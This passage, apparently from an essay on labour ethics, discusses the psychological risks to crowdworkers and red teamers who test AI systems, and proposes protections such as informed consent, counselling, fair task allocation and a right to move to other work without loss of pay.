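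Some crowdworkers don't know what they are agreeing to. *Locating Risk* (2025) notes that, as software takes over routine labelling, crowdworkers increasingly get the sensitive tasks, including simulating harmful behaviour to test AI. Task designers have to decide how much to tell them about the risks beforehand. A vague warning about "sensitive content" could refer to swearing or to child abuse.

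Research on red teamers also tends to miss people who test models at home for a few hours a week. About 78% of respondents to Zhang and colleagues' survey were full-time employees, and most of the rest were full-time contractors.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* suggests that red teamers form an organization across companies, modelled on the American actors' union. It could bargain for paid time to recover after difficult work and arrange health insurance. That may take years. In the meantime, an AI company could require its suppliers to provide counselling and to continue paying for it for a period after a project ends, since symptoms can appear or continue long after someone stops seeing the content.

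### Hiring people for a trait that harms them

People take dangerous jobs for good reasons, and an anxious applicant may want to work in AI safety more than anyone. If she understands the risk, turning her down for her own good would be condescending and possibly illegal. But recruiting her for her anxiety is different, because that trait makes the work more harmful to her.

Kim and colleagues screened applicants for symptoms of trauma. They excluded seven who showed signs of hyperarousal, which includes hypervigilance, and gave them information about counselling. Hypervigilance after a trauma differs from a lifelong habit of looking for danger, but the two can look alike on a questionnaire. An AI company that recruited for watchfulness might seek out some of the people these researchers thought it wrong to expose for two hours.

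Researchers can screen people this way for a single study much more easily than employers can, because of the limits on medical questions described earlier. An employer that hired only on a test of finding planted faults would still take on some anxious people, and they would need the same protection as people hired for their anxiety.

Employers also have to share out the unpleasant work fairly. A participant in *Organization Matters* described managers replacing men with women until women did all the testing for pornographic content. A manager could just as easily give the most alarming transcripts to the tester who worries most, because she is so thorough with them. She might take the assignment as a compliment, even though it would give her the most exposure to the material that harms her most.

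Zhang and colleagues recommend explaining the likely effects of the work to applicants so that they can judge whether it suits them. One of their interviewees suggested asking new staff what they were comfortable with and offering other assignments. But applicants often can't tell whether the work suits them until they have tried it. One said they had expected "a really easy job". A right to move to other work at the same pay, without giving a medical reason, would protect people who find out only after they start that the work doesn't suit them.
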